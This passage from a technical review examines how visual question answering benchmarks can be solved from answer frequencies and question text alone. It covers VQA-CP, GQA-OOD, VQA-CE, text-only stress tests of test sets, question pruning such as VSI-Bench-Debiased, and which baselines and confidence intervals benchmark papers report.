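Kervadec and colleagues also trained a model that received GQA's list of the objects in each picture. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This suggests that models fall back on common answers largely because they don't recognise objects well enough. But GQA's questions were generated from the same annotations, so a mislabelled object would lower the accuracy of a model that works from the photograph but not of this one. Mislabelled objects may well be more common among the rare answers.

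The methods that did well on VQA-CP did badly on GQA-OOD. Learned-Mixin raised BUTD's score on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 52.0% but lowered its score on GQA-OOD's tail from 42.1% to 32.2%. It also lowered the score on ordinary GQA by 12 points, so it may have been poorly suited to that dataset. Even so, a high VQA-CP score was a poor predictor of accuracy on rare answers.

### VQA-CE: questions on which simple rules fail

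VQA-CP and GQA-OOD define rare answers by the question alone, so they can miss shortcuts that combine the question with the image. For example, "tennis" is already a good guess when a question asks about a sport, and it is a better one when the picture shows a tennis racket. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) introduced VQA-CE (for "counterexamples") to test for such shortcuts.

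"Beyond Question-Based Biases: Assessing Multimodal Shortcut Learning in Visual Question Answering" reduced each VQA v2 training example to a list of the words in the question, the objects that a detection program found in the image, and the answer. Another program then searched these lists for rules, which are combinations of words or objects that predict an answer. It kept a rule if its combination occurred in about eight or more training examples and its answer was right at least 30% of the time. This produced about 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which used both words and objects.

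One rule predicts "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was correct for 98.05% of 667 training examples and 98.97% of 291 validation examples. In one of the three validation examples it got wrong, the question was about the sports field in the background, and the answer was "soccer".

The researchers used the rules to divide VQA v2's validation questions into three groups. At least one matching rule gives the right answer for 147,681 "easy" questions, every matching rule is wrong for 63,298 counterexamples, and no rule applies to the remaining 3,375 questions. Researchers can test any model trained on VQA v2 on these groups without retraining it.

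| Method | All | Easy | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules themselves | 42.26 | 61.13 | 0.00 |
| Question only | 44.12 | 58.61 | 11.59 |
| SAN | 55.61 | 68.45 | 26.64 |
| BUTD | 63.52 | 76.69 | 33.91 |
| BLOCK | 63.89 | 77.65 | 32.91 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 80.50 | 39.24 |

BLOCK is slightly more accurate than BUTD overall but a point worse on the counterexamples, so its lead comes from questions that simple rules can answer. ViLBERT, which was pretrained on millions of captioned images, is better on both kinds of question.

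Shortcuts account for only some of the low scores on counterexamples. Questions whose answers are too rare or varied to have a reliable rule usually end up among the counterexamples, and annotators may also agree less on them. Human scores on both parts would show how much harder the counterexamples are in themselves.

More direct evidence comes from checking whether a model gives the same answers as a particular rule. One rule predicts "skateboarding" for certain sport questions when the picture contains a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation examples and was wrong on four. BUTD and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" all 31 times.

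Dancette and colleagues also tested seven of the methods that researchers had evaluated on VQA-CP. Six of them had raised BUTD's score on that benchmark by 4 to 19 points, but none of the seven raised its score on the counterexamples by more than 0.50 points. CSS raised the counterexample score by 0.45 points and lowered the score on the easy questions by 14.61.

### Whether a model should guess

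Hudson and Manning, who designed GQA, objected to the idea behind VQA-CP. They wrote that it penalizes models, "maybe unjustly", for learning noticeable features of their training data. They argued that an educated guess is a legitimate fallback that people use too.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that a model answering for the right reasons should recognize a black plate even if most plates in training were white. If it can't, its score on an ordinary test overstates its ability to recognize what an image shows.

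Probability theory supports part of each position. The best answer depends on what the image shows and on how common each answer is:

$$P(a \mid \text{image, question}) \propto P(\text{image} \mid a, \text{question})\,P(a \mid \text{question})$$

Suppose 90% of plates in training were white and 10% black, and a blurred image is three times as likely if the plate is black. The probability that it is black is then

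$$\frac{0.1 \times 3}{0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1} = 25\%$$

"White" is the sensible answer, although the image favors black. If the image is clear and 99 times as likely with a black plate as with a white one, the probability of black rises to 92% and the frequencies no longer matter much. A model with good vision should therefore do fairly well on VQA-CP even if it has learned the frequencies, but one with poor vision will do badly even if it weighs the evidence perfectly, and will score much like a model that ignores the image.

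The two sides partly agree, since both see a use for some prior knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that future models could use knowledge such as the usual color of the sky when visual recognition is uncertain. Gokhale and colleagues distinguish learning that "What sport" calls for the name of a sport, which a model needs to learn, from learning to answer "tennis" every time.

Whether a guess is reasonable also depends on where people will use the model. Most roses are red or another familiar color almost everywhere, so learning this usually helps a model. The frequencies in VQA-CP's training set result only from how its designers divided the questions. A model gains nothing from them elsewhere, but continuing to rely on them is only weak evidence that it would do poorly in ordinary use. GQA-OOD avoids this problem by leaving the training data unchanged and measuring how much accuracy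 a model loses on less common answers.

### What pretraining changed

By 2022, most leading models had first trained on millions of images with captions. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, tested whether this made them less dependent on answer frequencies. They used ViLBERT and ALBEF, and made versions of ALBEF that chose from a fixed list of answers or wrote free text:

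| Version of ALBEF | Captioned images | VQA v2 | VQA-CP | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | None | 64.0 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
| Fixed list | 14 million | 70.3 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| Free text | None | 61.4 | 36.6 | 24.8 |
| Free text | 4 million | 71.0 | 49.2 | 21.8 |
| Free text | 14 million | 72.1 | 49.6 | 22.5 |

Every version of both models lost about 22 points or more. The researchers concluded that the models still relied too heavily on how often answers appeared in training. They noted that CF-VQA, an older kind of network designed to counter this problem, lost only about 10 points. But the objections to methods designed around VQA-CP apply to that comparison too.

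The size of the drop is also a poor measure of progress. Pretraining raised the fixed-list version's VQA-CP score by five points, but its drop still grew from 23.9 to 25.1 points. The free-text version gained 13 points on VQA-CP. Even with pretraining, both versions scored far lower on VQA-CP than on VQA v2.

Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues also tried a less artificial change, training a model on one of four datasets (VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz) and testing it on another. The model was always less accurate than one trained on the test dataset's own training questions. The smallest gap was 5.3 points, and the largest gaps were on VizWiz. Restricting the test to questions whose answers were also on the first dataset's answer list narrowed most of the gaps but did not close them.

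Some errors seemed to come from answer frequencies learned in training. A ViLBERT model trained on VQA v2 often answered "2" to Visual Genome questions when the answer was "1". One trained on Visual Genome sometimes said that a skateboarder with no protective gear was wearing a helmet. Other errors were differences in wording, such as "table" instead of "on table". When people rather than a program marked the answers, accuracy rose by as much as 33.5 points, and the gaps between datasets narrowed but did not disappear.

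### Models that have not trained on the benchmark

VQA-CP works only if researchers control the training data. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, show what happens when that condition fails. They tested PaliGemma-3B, a small general model, before and after training it on the ordinary VQA v2 training set:

| | VQA v2 | VQA-CP | VQA-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on VQA v2 | 54.42 | 54.29 | 30.68 |
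| After training on VQA v2 | 86.29 | 86.21 | 71.73 |

PaliGemma's accuracy no longer drops on VQA-CP, but this does not mean that it has stopped relying on frequencies. Before the extra training, it had not learned VQA-CP's reversed frequencies, so the test was just another sample of VQA questions. The extra training made the test even less informative, because it probably included many of the test questions. VQA-CP draws its test questions from both the training and validation parts of VQA v2, and the training part is about two thirds of the total.

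VQA-CE does not have that overlap, because all its questions come from the validation part. Before training on VQA v2, PaliGemma scored 24 points lower on VQA-CE than on VQA v2. After training, it scored 15 points lower. If the training had mainly taught the model VQA v2's shortcuts, the gap should have grown. The gap itself may exist because the counterexamples are harder for other reasons, or because PaliGemma learned similar shortcuts from its earlier training.

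The results on GQA-OOD are similar. PaliGemma scored 12 points lower on GQA-OOD than on GQA before any GQA training, and 13 points lower after training on a tenth of GQA's questions. Much of that gap therefore can't come from learning GQA's own answer frequencies. It could still reflect frequencies in the world, since a model trained on web images will also have seen more red roses than blue ones.

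It is hard to tell which answers were rare in a general model's training data. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) point out in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* that these models learn from web-scale data that outsiders cannot inspect. Researchers are still building tests of unfamiliar data for them, including *OODBench* (2026), but they usually have to estimate which data is unfamiliar.

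GQA-OOD's division into head and tail can still be useful for general models, because it shows whether a model does worse when the answer is unusual for the object, whatever the reason. VQA-CP's test questions alone don't show this. Training a general model on VQA-CP's training set would restore the shift in answer frequencies between training and test, but the score would then depend heavily on how the researchers did that training.

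## Audits that train a text-only model on the test questions

VQA v1 has hundreds of thousands of training questions, so researchers could train a blind network on them and measure how well it scored from the answer frequencies alone. Most current benchmarks have only a test set. An ordinary blind test shows what a model can already answer without the image, but not how much more it could answer after learning the benchmark's own patterns. Brown and colleagues measure this by training a text-only model on the test questions themselves. They intend it as a check for designers to run before releasing a benchmark, not as a way to prepare models for it.

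### Training on four fifths of the test

The Test-set Stress-Test works as follows:

1. Split the test questions at random into five equal parts.
2. Train a text-only language model on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the parts.
3. Score the model on the fifth part.
4. Start again with a different part held out, until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
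5. Subtract the score that the same model gets with no such training.

If s(x) is the trained model's score on question x, and s<sub>0</sub>(x) is the untrained model's, the gain over N questions is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \left[s(x) - s_0(x)\right]$$

The subtraction removes most of the effect of the model's earlier training. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a fairly small open model from 2024. The whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one GPU for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

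On a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. A model that gives it 40%, and 20% to each of three others, earns 0.4 even though it would choose correctly. On numerical questions, s(x) is the mean relative accuracy, which gives partial credit for near misses. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, states the formula for a true value y and an answer ŷ:

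$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta \in \{0.5,\,0.55,\,\dots,\,0.95\}} \mathbb{1}\left(\frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y} < 1 - \theta\right)$$

If there are three chairs and the model answers "2", the error is one third. That is within four of the ten limits (50%, 45%, 40% and 35%), so the answer scores 40%.

### Results on five benchmarks

Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without the images on four of the benchmarks. Its scores are based on the options it chose, so they are not directly comparable with Qwen2-7B's.

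| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, trained on the other parts | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |

The CV-Bench gain is the least certain. The untrained model often began its reply with a word instead of an option letter, and the researchers replaced such replies with a random option. If they had marked these replies wrong, the gain would have been 18.4 points, but some of it would have come from learning the answer format. The gain also varied between 13 and 18 points across repeated runs.

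GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but Qwen2-7B gained nothing from training on other MMMU questions. This is further evidence that models that answer MMMU questions correctly without the images do so mostly from knowledge. In an example from *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a question about a political cartoon asks who most strongly supported the Grange. A text-only model identified the Grange as a farmers' organization and correctly chose "Western farmers".

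The −0.7 probably understates what Qwen2-7B learned. When scored only on the option it ranked highest, the model gained 5.4 points of accuracy on MMMU. Training presumably helped it choose better while making it less confident.

In an ordinary blind test, the untrained model scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two look about equally hard to guess. After training, the model gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench, a difference that the ordinary test alone would not have shown.

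Some of the gain could come from questions that share a video. A question showing that the sofa appears before the lamp can help the model answer another question about the same room. When the researchers kept all the questions about a scene in the same part of the data, the VSI-Bench gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so shared scenes explain little of it. Shared scenes mattered more for a random forest, a simpler model that used hand-picked features such as an object's average size. Its score fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

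A benchmark that shows only a small gain can still contain learnable patterns, because a stronger model might find more, and a text-only model cannot detect patterns that involve the image. Small test sets are a particular problem. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) used a similar five-part check on a benchmark of 300 questions, some of them unanswerable. The probe, given only the question, distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions no better than chance. But it trained on only about 240 questions each time, which may have been too few to reveal a modest skew.

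### The skew behind the gains

The questions in CV-Bench and in seven of VSI-Bench's eight tasks come from templates, so this skew comes from the scenes in the benchmark and the rules for generating questions. Visual priming and annotators' favourite subjects can't explain it, because nobody looked at a picture and decided what to ask.

A rule for selecting questions helped skew the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions. *ReVSI* reports that the answer is "2" for 53% of them. The benchmark's designers excluded objects that appear only once because they considered those questions too easy. That made "2" the lowest possible answer, and most rooms contain few copies of any object. Always answering "2" scores 62% because it also earns 40% credit whenever the answer is "3". The extra nine points imply that "3" is the answer to about 23% of the questions.

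The skew towards books and away from bookcases in CV-Bench's depth questions may partly reflect how people photograph rooms, with books on a table in front of the camera and bookcases against the far wall.

Object sizes are predictable too. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so their sizes are much harder to guess. Always giving the most common answer scored 29.9% on the size questions. The random forest used by Brown and colleagues scored 61.4%, mostly by giving the typical size for each kind of object.

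A model can learn these patterns without training on the test questions. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 questions made from other scenes with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7% to 57.1%) and 18.8 points without it (from 25.9% to 44.7%).

*ReVSI* has more direct evidence that some models answer counting questions by habit. For 997 counting questions, the researchers removed every frame that showed the object, which made the correct answer zero. People always answered correctly. Cambrian-S-7B, which had trained on spatial questions like VSI-Bench's, was right 1.1% of the time, and never when the video was completely black. InternVL3.5-38B, which had no such training, usually answered "2" about the black videos. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered zero for all of the black videos, but for only half of the videos with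 the object removed.

### Removing the guessable questions

Designers can also use the score s(x) to choose which questions to rewrite or remove. Brown and colleagues propose Iterative Bias Pruning, which removes the questions with the highest scores, reruns the test on the rest, and repeats until it has removed a set number or no remaining score is above a chosen limit. Repeating the test matters because each removal changes the answer frequencies. If designers deleted every VSI-Bench counting question whose answer is "2", then "3" would be right for about half of the remaining counting questions.

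The released version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, was instead filtered with hand-written rules for each type of question. One rule, for example, is based on how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The rules removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it.

A lower blind score is what anyone would expect after removing the easiest questions to guess. The vision-blind gap, which grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, gives a better idea of whether the remaining questions depend more on the video. To check that a smaller test does not widen the gap by itself, the researchers also removed the same number of questions at random:

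| Questions removed | Share removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.4 |
| At random | 54% | 12.4 |
| By the hand-written rules | 54% | 16.7 |
| By Iterative Bias Pruning, equally from every type | 54% | 14.1 |
| By Iterative Bias Pruning, with the hand-written version's numbers for each type | 54% | 14.5–14.7 |
| By Iterative Bias Pruning, without regard to type | 19.5% | 12.4 |

The automatic method, which used the random forest's scores, widened the gap about half as much as the hand-written rules did. It did not widen the gap at all when it removed only a fifth of the questions without regard to type.

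The hand-written rules also changed the mix of questions by removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, which raised the share of easy questions in that task from 22% to 55%. Random removal does not control for this change, but the equal-removal row does because it keeps the original mix of types. That row suggests that the changed mix is not the only reason gaps widened. *ReTAC* (2026) averages the eight tasks equally when it uses VSI-Bench-Debiased, which corrects for task size but not for the shift towards easy questions within one task.

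The gap widened substantially for only two of the seven models Brown and colleagues tested, the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B and Cambrian-S, which had the highest blind scores to begin with. For the other five, it changed by −0.5 to 2.2 points. This makes sense if the removed questions mainly benefited models that had learned VSI-Bench's patterns.

On MMMU, where the text-only model had learned little from the test questions, removing questions had no clear effect. Removing the 100 questions with the largest gains changed one model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which is within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals.

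Which questions get removed depends heavily on the probe. Replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B left only 60% of the 1,000 VSI-Bench questions with the largest gains unchanged. The language model and the random forest agreed even less. The language model would remove 200 questions and the random forest 1,000, with 68 in common, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The low agreement may be partly because the two methods ranked questions differently.

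A lower score on VSI-Bench-Debiased is hard to interpret without a blind score. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its models lost 6.3 points there and takes the modest drop as evidence of real spatial understanding. But LLaVA-Video-7B lost 5.4 points before its fine-tuning, so a drop of about that size could just mean that the remaining questions are harder. Comparing models on the same questions avoids this problem. *SpatialDuet* (2026) reports that its lead over a smaller version of Cambrian-S is about the same on the debiased questions as on the full set.

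### Rebuilding instead of removing

Brown and colleagues did not repeat their test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so it may contain new skews. Plenty of the old ones seem to remain, because fine-tuning still raised the blind score on it by 11.7 points. *ReVSI* took the more expensive route of relabelling objects in 381 scenes by hand and generating new questions. It brought back objects that appear once and added questions that count two kinds of object together. Always giving the most common answer then scored less on most numerical tasks, but more on distances:

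| Task | VSI-Bench | ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 62.1 | 52.2 |
| Object size | 29.9 | 17.4 |
| Room size | 33.1 | 20.9 |
| Distance between objects | 32.0 | 40.1 |

On VSI-Bench's counting questions, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 74.0% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.3%, well below the score for always answering "2". On ReVSI's new questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, 60.1% to 46.9%. Skew may not explain the whole reversal, because ReVSI also corrected many wrong labels.

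### Filtering with untrained language models

Other designers remove questions that language models can answer without the images, but don't train the models on the test questions. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) used this method to build MMStar from six existing benchmarks. Eight language models tried 22,401 questions without the images, and the researchers kept the 11,607 that at most two models answered correctly. Three experts then chose 1,500 of these by hand.

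Luck probably accounts for some of the removals. If all eight models guessed independently among four options, three or more would be right on 32% of the questions. But at least six of the eight models were right on 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, compared with the less than 1% expected from guessing.

The paper also proposes two measures. If S<sub>v</sub> is a model's score with images, S<sub>wv</sub> its score without them, and S<sub>t</sub> the score of the language model it was built from, then

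$$\text{multi-modal gain} = S_v - S_{wv} \qquad \text{multi-modal leakage} = \max(0,\ S_{wv} - S_t)$$

The gain is the same as the vision-blind gap. The leakage is meant to show whether a model's training on images included test questions. Across 16 models, the gain averaged 5.8 points on MMMU and 20.0 on MMStar, and the leakage averaged 4.9 points on MMMU and 1.9 on MMStar.

Leakage can also rise because a model guesses more often. On SEED, a benchmark of questions about everyday images, GPT-4V's leakage was 18.3 points. The language model behind it scored 10.1%, below the 24.3% expected from random guessing, presumably because it often refused to answer. When given two worked examples, it scored 26.8%, which would cut the leakage to 1.6 points.

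Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, checked how well MMStar's filter had worked. On 20.2% of the questions, three newer models were, on average, no more accurate with the image than without it. Most of that was coincidence, since the figure was still 17.0% after the no-image results were shuffled among the questions. The remaining 3.2 points came mainly from mathematics and science, where knowledge can most easily replace the image. Of the 303 questions in the 20.2%, all three models were wrong both with and without the image on 164, and right without it on only 26.

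Yue and colleagues filtered MMMU with four language models, each of which tried every question ten times. They dropped a question if at least three of the models got it right more than half the time. They then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and removed 70 more questions during a human review.

| | MMMU | Filtered, about 4 options | Filtered, about 10 options |
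|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 |
| Most frequent option | 26.8 | 27.8 | 12.1 |

The extra options lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.7 points, more than twice as much as the filter did. Fewer lucky guesses can explain about half of that drop. If GPT-4o knew the answers to 53% of the filtered questions and guessed the rest at random, it would score 64.7% with the original options and about 59% with the extra ones. The new wrong answers may also have been more tempting than the old ones.

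Filters like these remove questions that particular models could answer at the time. They suit MMMU, where the main problem is that models can answer questions from knowledge alone. They would do less for VSI-Bench, where a model guesses many answers correctly only after training on the test questions.

### Audits of crowd-written questions

Brown and colleagues did not run their test on VQA v1 or VQA v2. Both have official training sets, so the question-only networks described earlier already measure much the same thing.

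The rules that Dancette and colleagues extracted from VQA v2 also show that patterns carry over to new questions. About 50,000 of these rules used only the words of the question. Of all the rules extracted, as many were right at least 90% of the time on the validation questions as on the training questions.

*DatBench* (2026) audited VQA v2 and 32 other datasets by giving 27 small models the questions without the images. It reports that models could answer over 70% of the VQA v2 questions this way. For example, one model correctly answered "What color is the toilet?" by reasoning that most toilets are white. The 70% is not comparable with a single model's accuracy without images, because each question had 27 chances of a correct answer. For most open-ended datasets, *DatBench* removed a question if even one model answered it correctly, but it required more correct answers where guessing was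 easier.

None of the 27 models was trained on VQA v2 for the audit, so the audit does not separate knowledge about toilets from knowledge about VQA v2. Measuring how much a model's score changes after training on VQA v2's text would help separate the two, provided that the model had not already seen the dataset, which has been public since 2017.

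## What benchmark papers and model reports publish beside accuracy

Many of these weaknesses became known only after other researchers re-examined a benchmark following its release. Readers of the original paper, or of a developer's report on a new model, have to judge an accuracy figure from what is published with it.

### What five benchmark papers include

Six kinds of figure help readers interpret reported accuracy: a majority baseline, a blind score, scores by question type, scores by answer frequency, the distribution of answers, and confidence intervals. The table below covers the papers on VQA v2 (Goyal and colleagues), VizWiz (Gurari and colleagues) and GQA (Hudson and Manning), along with two newer ones, *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) and *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced VSI-Bench. A dash means the figure is not in the paper's main text.

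| | VQA v2 | VizWiz | GQA | MMMU | VSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 25.98% | – | 28.93% and 31.31% | 25.8% | 34.0% |
| Blind score | 44.26% | – | 41.07% | 33.8% (GPT-4) | 14.5% (GPT-4o, in the appendix) |
| Scores by question type | 3 answer types | 4 answer types | 5 forms, 5 subjects | 6 disciplines | 8 tasks |
| Scores by answer frequency | – | – | – | – | – |
| Answer distribution | By question type | Word cloud | Selected groups | – | – |
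| Confidence intervals | – | – | – | – | – |

All five papers break accuracy down by type of question, but none shows whether models do worse on rare answers. GQA's distribution score comes closest to doing so. Kervadec and colleagues later published separate GQA scores for frequent (head) and rare (tail) answers.

VizWiz has the biggest reporting gaps. Gurari and colleagues trained a question-only model, but just to predict whether a question was answerable. Their word cloud of popular answers leaves out "unanswerable" and "unsuitable image". More than half of one leading model's score came from unanswerable questions, so a majority baseline would have been especially useful.

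The majority baselines in the table are calculated in different ways. VQA v2's is the score for answering "yes" to every question, while GQA's two figures use the most common answer within a group of questions. MMMU's uses the most frequent option letter within each subject, so it doesn't reveal a skew in the answers themselves, like the one towards "books" in CV-Bench.

VSI-Bench shows why it is useful to report both a blind score and a majority baseline. The videos seem to have helped GPT-4o a lot, since it scored 34.0% with them and 14.5% without them. However, its score with the videos was no higher than the 34.0% obtained by always giving the most common answer for each task. Seven of the 12 open models that Yang and colleagues tested did worse than the chance baselines.

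Some 2026 benchmarks also publish blind results, which are scores for models that aren't shown the images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, for example, gives a blind score for GPT-6 Astra. *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, a Polish benchmark, tests models once without the image and once without the question. The second test can reveal items that models can answer from the image and answer options alone, which a blind test would miss.

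*SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test of memory for long first-person videos, reports that Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% on 1,017 four-option questions when given only the text, without the videos. Random guessing would average 25% and usually score within about 2.7 points of that on a test of this size. The paper concludes that information leakage is minimal, but a near-chance score isn't enough to establish that. Qwen2-7B also scored close to chance on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, then scored higher after Brown and colleagues trained it on other questions from the test.

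### One accuracy score, two blind scores

Suppose a model scores 70% on two tests of 1,000 questions each. Without the images, it scores 30% on one test and 60% on the other. If a perfect score is possible on both, the figures allow these conclusions:

| | Blind score 30% | Blind score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-blind gap | 40 points | 10 points |
| Share of the room above the blind score that the model filled | 57% | 25% |
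| Questions that went from wrong to right with the image | 40–70% | 10–40% |
| Questions that went from right to wrong with the image | 0–30% | 0–30% |

The last two rows are ranges because the gap is a net figure. With the 60% blind score, the gap could come from 100 wrong answers corrected and no right answers spoiled, or from 400 corrected and 300 spoiled. The 70% accuracy is therefore much better evidence that the model used the images on the test with the 30% blind score, but a 60% blind score does not prove that the model ignored them.

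If giving the most common answer for each question type scores 58%, answer frequencies alone could account for nearly all of the 60%. If that baseline scores only 27%, the model must be getting more from the questions, perhaps from world knowledge or clues in the wording. The answer distribution shows which answers make guessing easy, and scores by question type show where the image helped.

Scores by answer frequency show how much worse a model does on questions with rare answers, which the blind score cannot show. Suppose three quarters of the questions have common answers. A model that gets 85% of those and 25% of the rest right scores 70% overall, and so does one that gets 72% and 64%. The second model would be the safer choice for someone who expects to ask about unusual things.

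Confidence intervals do not measure skew, since a program that guesses can have a very precise score. They do show whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which here gives 70% ± 2.8 points. The interval for the vision-blind gap also depends on how many answers changed. If b answers went from wrong to right and c went from right to wrong, it is

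$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Readers can't calculate the margin of error on the ten-point gap from the two accuracies alone, because it also depends on how many answers changed when the image was added. The margin is 1.9 points if the image made 100 wrong answers right and no right answers wrong, but 5.1 points if it made 400 wrong answers right and 300 right answers wrong.

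These formulas also assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one image. If a model misreads the image, it may get all of them wrong. With m questions per image and a correlation of ρ between their scores, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For six questions and a correlation of 0.2, that doubles the variance and makes the interval 1.4 times as wide. *RAMP* (2026), a study of how the way a model's answer is read off affects its score, accounts for this by resampling whole images. It draws 1,000 random samples of images, keeping all the questions about each image together, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

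### When developers supply the scores

A majority baseline depends only on the test, so readers can compare a published baseline with any model's score on that test. A blind score, which a model gets without seeing the images, also depends on the model, so an old one can mislead readers about a newer model.

MMMU's results table includes scores that developers supplied for their own models in 2024, after the benchmark's release. For Claude 3 Opus (59.4%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (62.2%) and GPT-4o (69.1%), it gives only the overall score on the 900 validation questions, not scores for the 10,500 test questions or the six disciplines. Other developers' models, such as Qwen-VL-MAX, have all of these scores. With 900 questions, each score has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so Gemini's lead over Claude could easily be due to chance.

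The best blind score in the same table is 34.9%, from the text-only GPT-4. Set beside it, GPT-4o's 69.1% looks much like the invented result with a blind score of 30%. But Brown and colleagues later found that GPT-4o itself scored 52.3% without the images on the multiple-choice questions, which puts it closer to the case with a blind score of 60%. (The comparison is rough, because they left out the open questions and allowed only very short replies.)

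People who quote a benchmark score also tend to omit the baselines. In the introduction to their MMMU paper, Yue and colleagues mention that the model CogVLM scored 85% on VQA v2, but not that a question-only network had scored 44.26%. Goyal and colleagues had asked researchers to compare their VQA v2 results with a table that includes the question-only score. A remark in an introduction is weak evidence of how well researchers followed this request in their results sections, but many readers encounter such scores in introductions.

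Without a blind score, it can also be hard to tell why a model did well. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) ranks GPT-5 at or near the top on VSI-Bench and suggests its advantage probably comes from what it learned about geometry in training, much as people rely on the typical sizes of objects. Running GPT-5 on the object-size questions without the videos would test this directly.

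### Blind runs in evaluation toolkits

Many researchers test models with a shared toolkit, such as VLMEvalKit or LMMs-Eval, which downloads the benchmark, runs the model and scores its answers. In 2026, Degtiarev and colleagues added a blind mode to VLMEvalKit that removes the images, leaves the text unchanged, and saves the results beside those of the ordinary run. They know of no earlier checks on benchmark quality in either toolkit, but researchers could already do blind runs themselves, as Yang and colleagues, who mainly used LMMs-Eval, did for VSI-Bench.

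Six automatic checks accompany the blind mode. One compares accuracy with and without the image, and another counts how often each option letter is correct. Others flag questions on which every model chose the same supposedly wrong answer, or whose options are nearly identical. None of the six counts how often each answer's text, rather than its letter, is correct, so a benchmark could pass them all with "2" as the answer to half its counting questions. The checks also work poorly on yes/no questions. On HallusionBench, a yes/no test built around visual illusions, ranking questions by how much the image helped was no better than chance at identifying those designed to require it.

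A blind mode does not settle how to treat a model that declines to guess. In the MMStar runs, the share of replies from which the software could not read an answer changed as follows:

| Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Ristretto-3B | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| gpt-5-nano | 10.3% | 67.5% |

Two published blind scores for GPT-4o on VSI-Bench conflict, possibly because of refusals to guess. Yang and colleagues report an average of 14.5% over all eight tasks. Brown and colleagues report 34.0% on the multiple-choice questions, which make up four of the eight tasks, so the average would be about 17% even if GPT-4o scored zero on the other four. The two groups probably used different prompts or treated refusals differently, though they may also have weighted the tasks differently.

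Removing the image can also make a model worse at reading text. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) gave LLaVA text-only exam questions and found that it consistently did worse than Vicuna, the language model inside it. A model's blind score may therefore understate how well the questions can be answered from their text alone. It would help to test the underlying language model too, as MMStar's leakage measure does, and to publish the share of questions that a model left unanswered.

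### Published guidance

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires submissions to include a checklist, and one item is whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) includes a completed copy, with "yes" for this item and a reference to the paper's 95% intervals for comparisons between models that received both image and text and models that received only one. But the checklist covers only NeurIPS submissions, and all five benchmarks in the first table appeared at another conference, CVPR.

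Other guidance covers human scores, which readers need to judge how much of a benchmark a model has mastered. Kang and colleagues recommend showing participants the question before the image and letting them look for as long as they like. They also want papers to state the time limit, image size, viewing distance, number of participants and how often the participants agreed.

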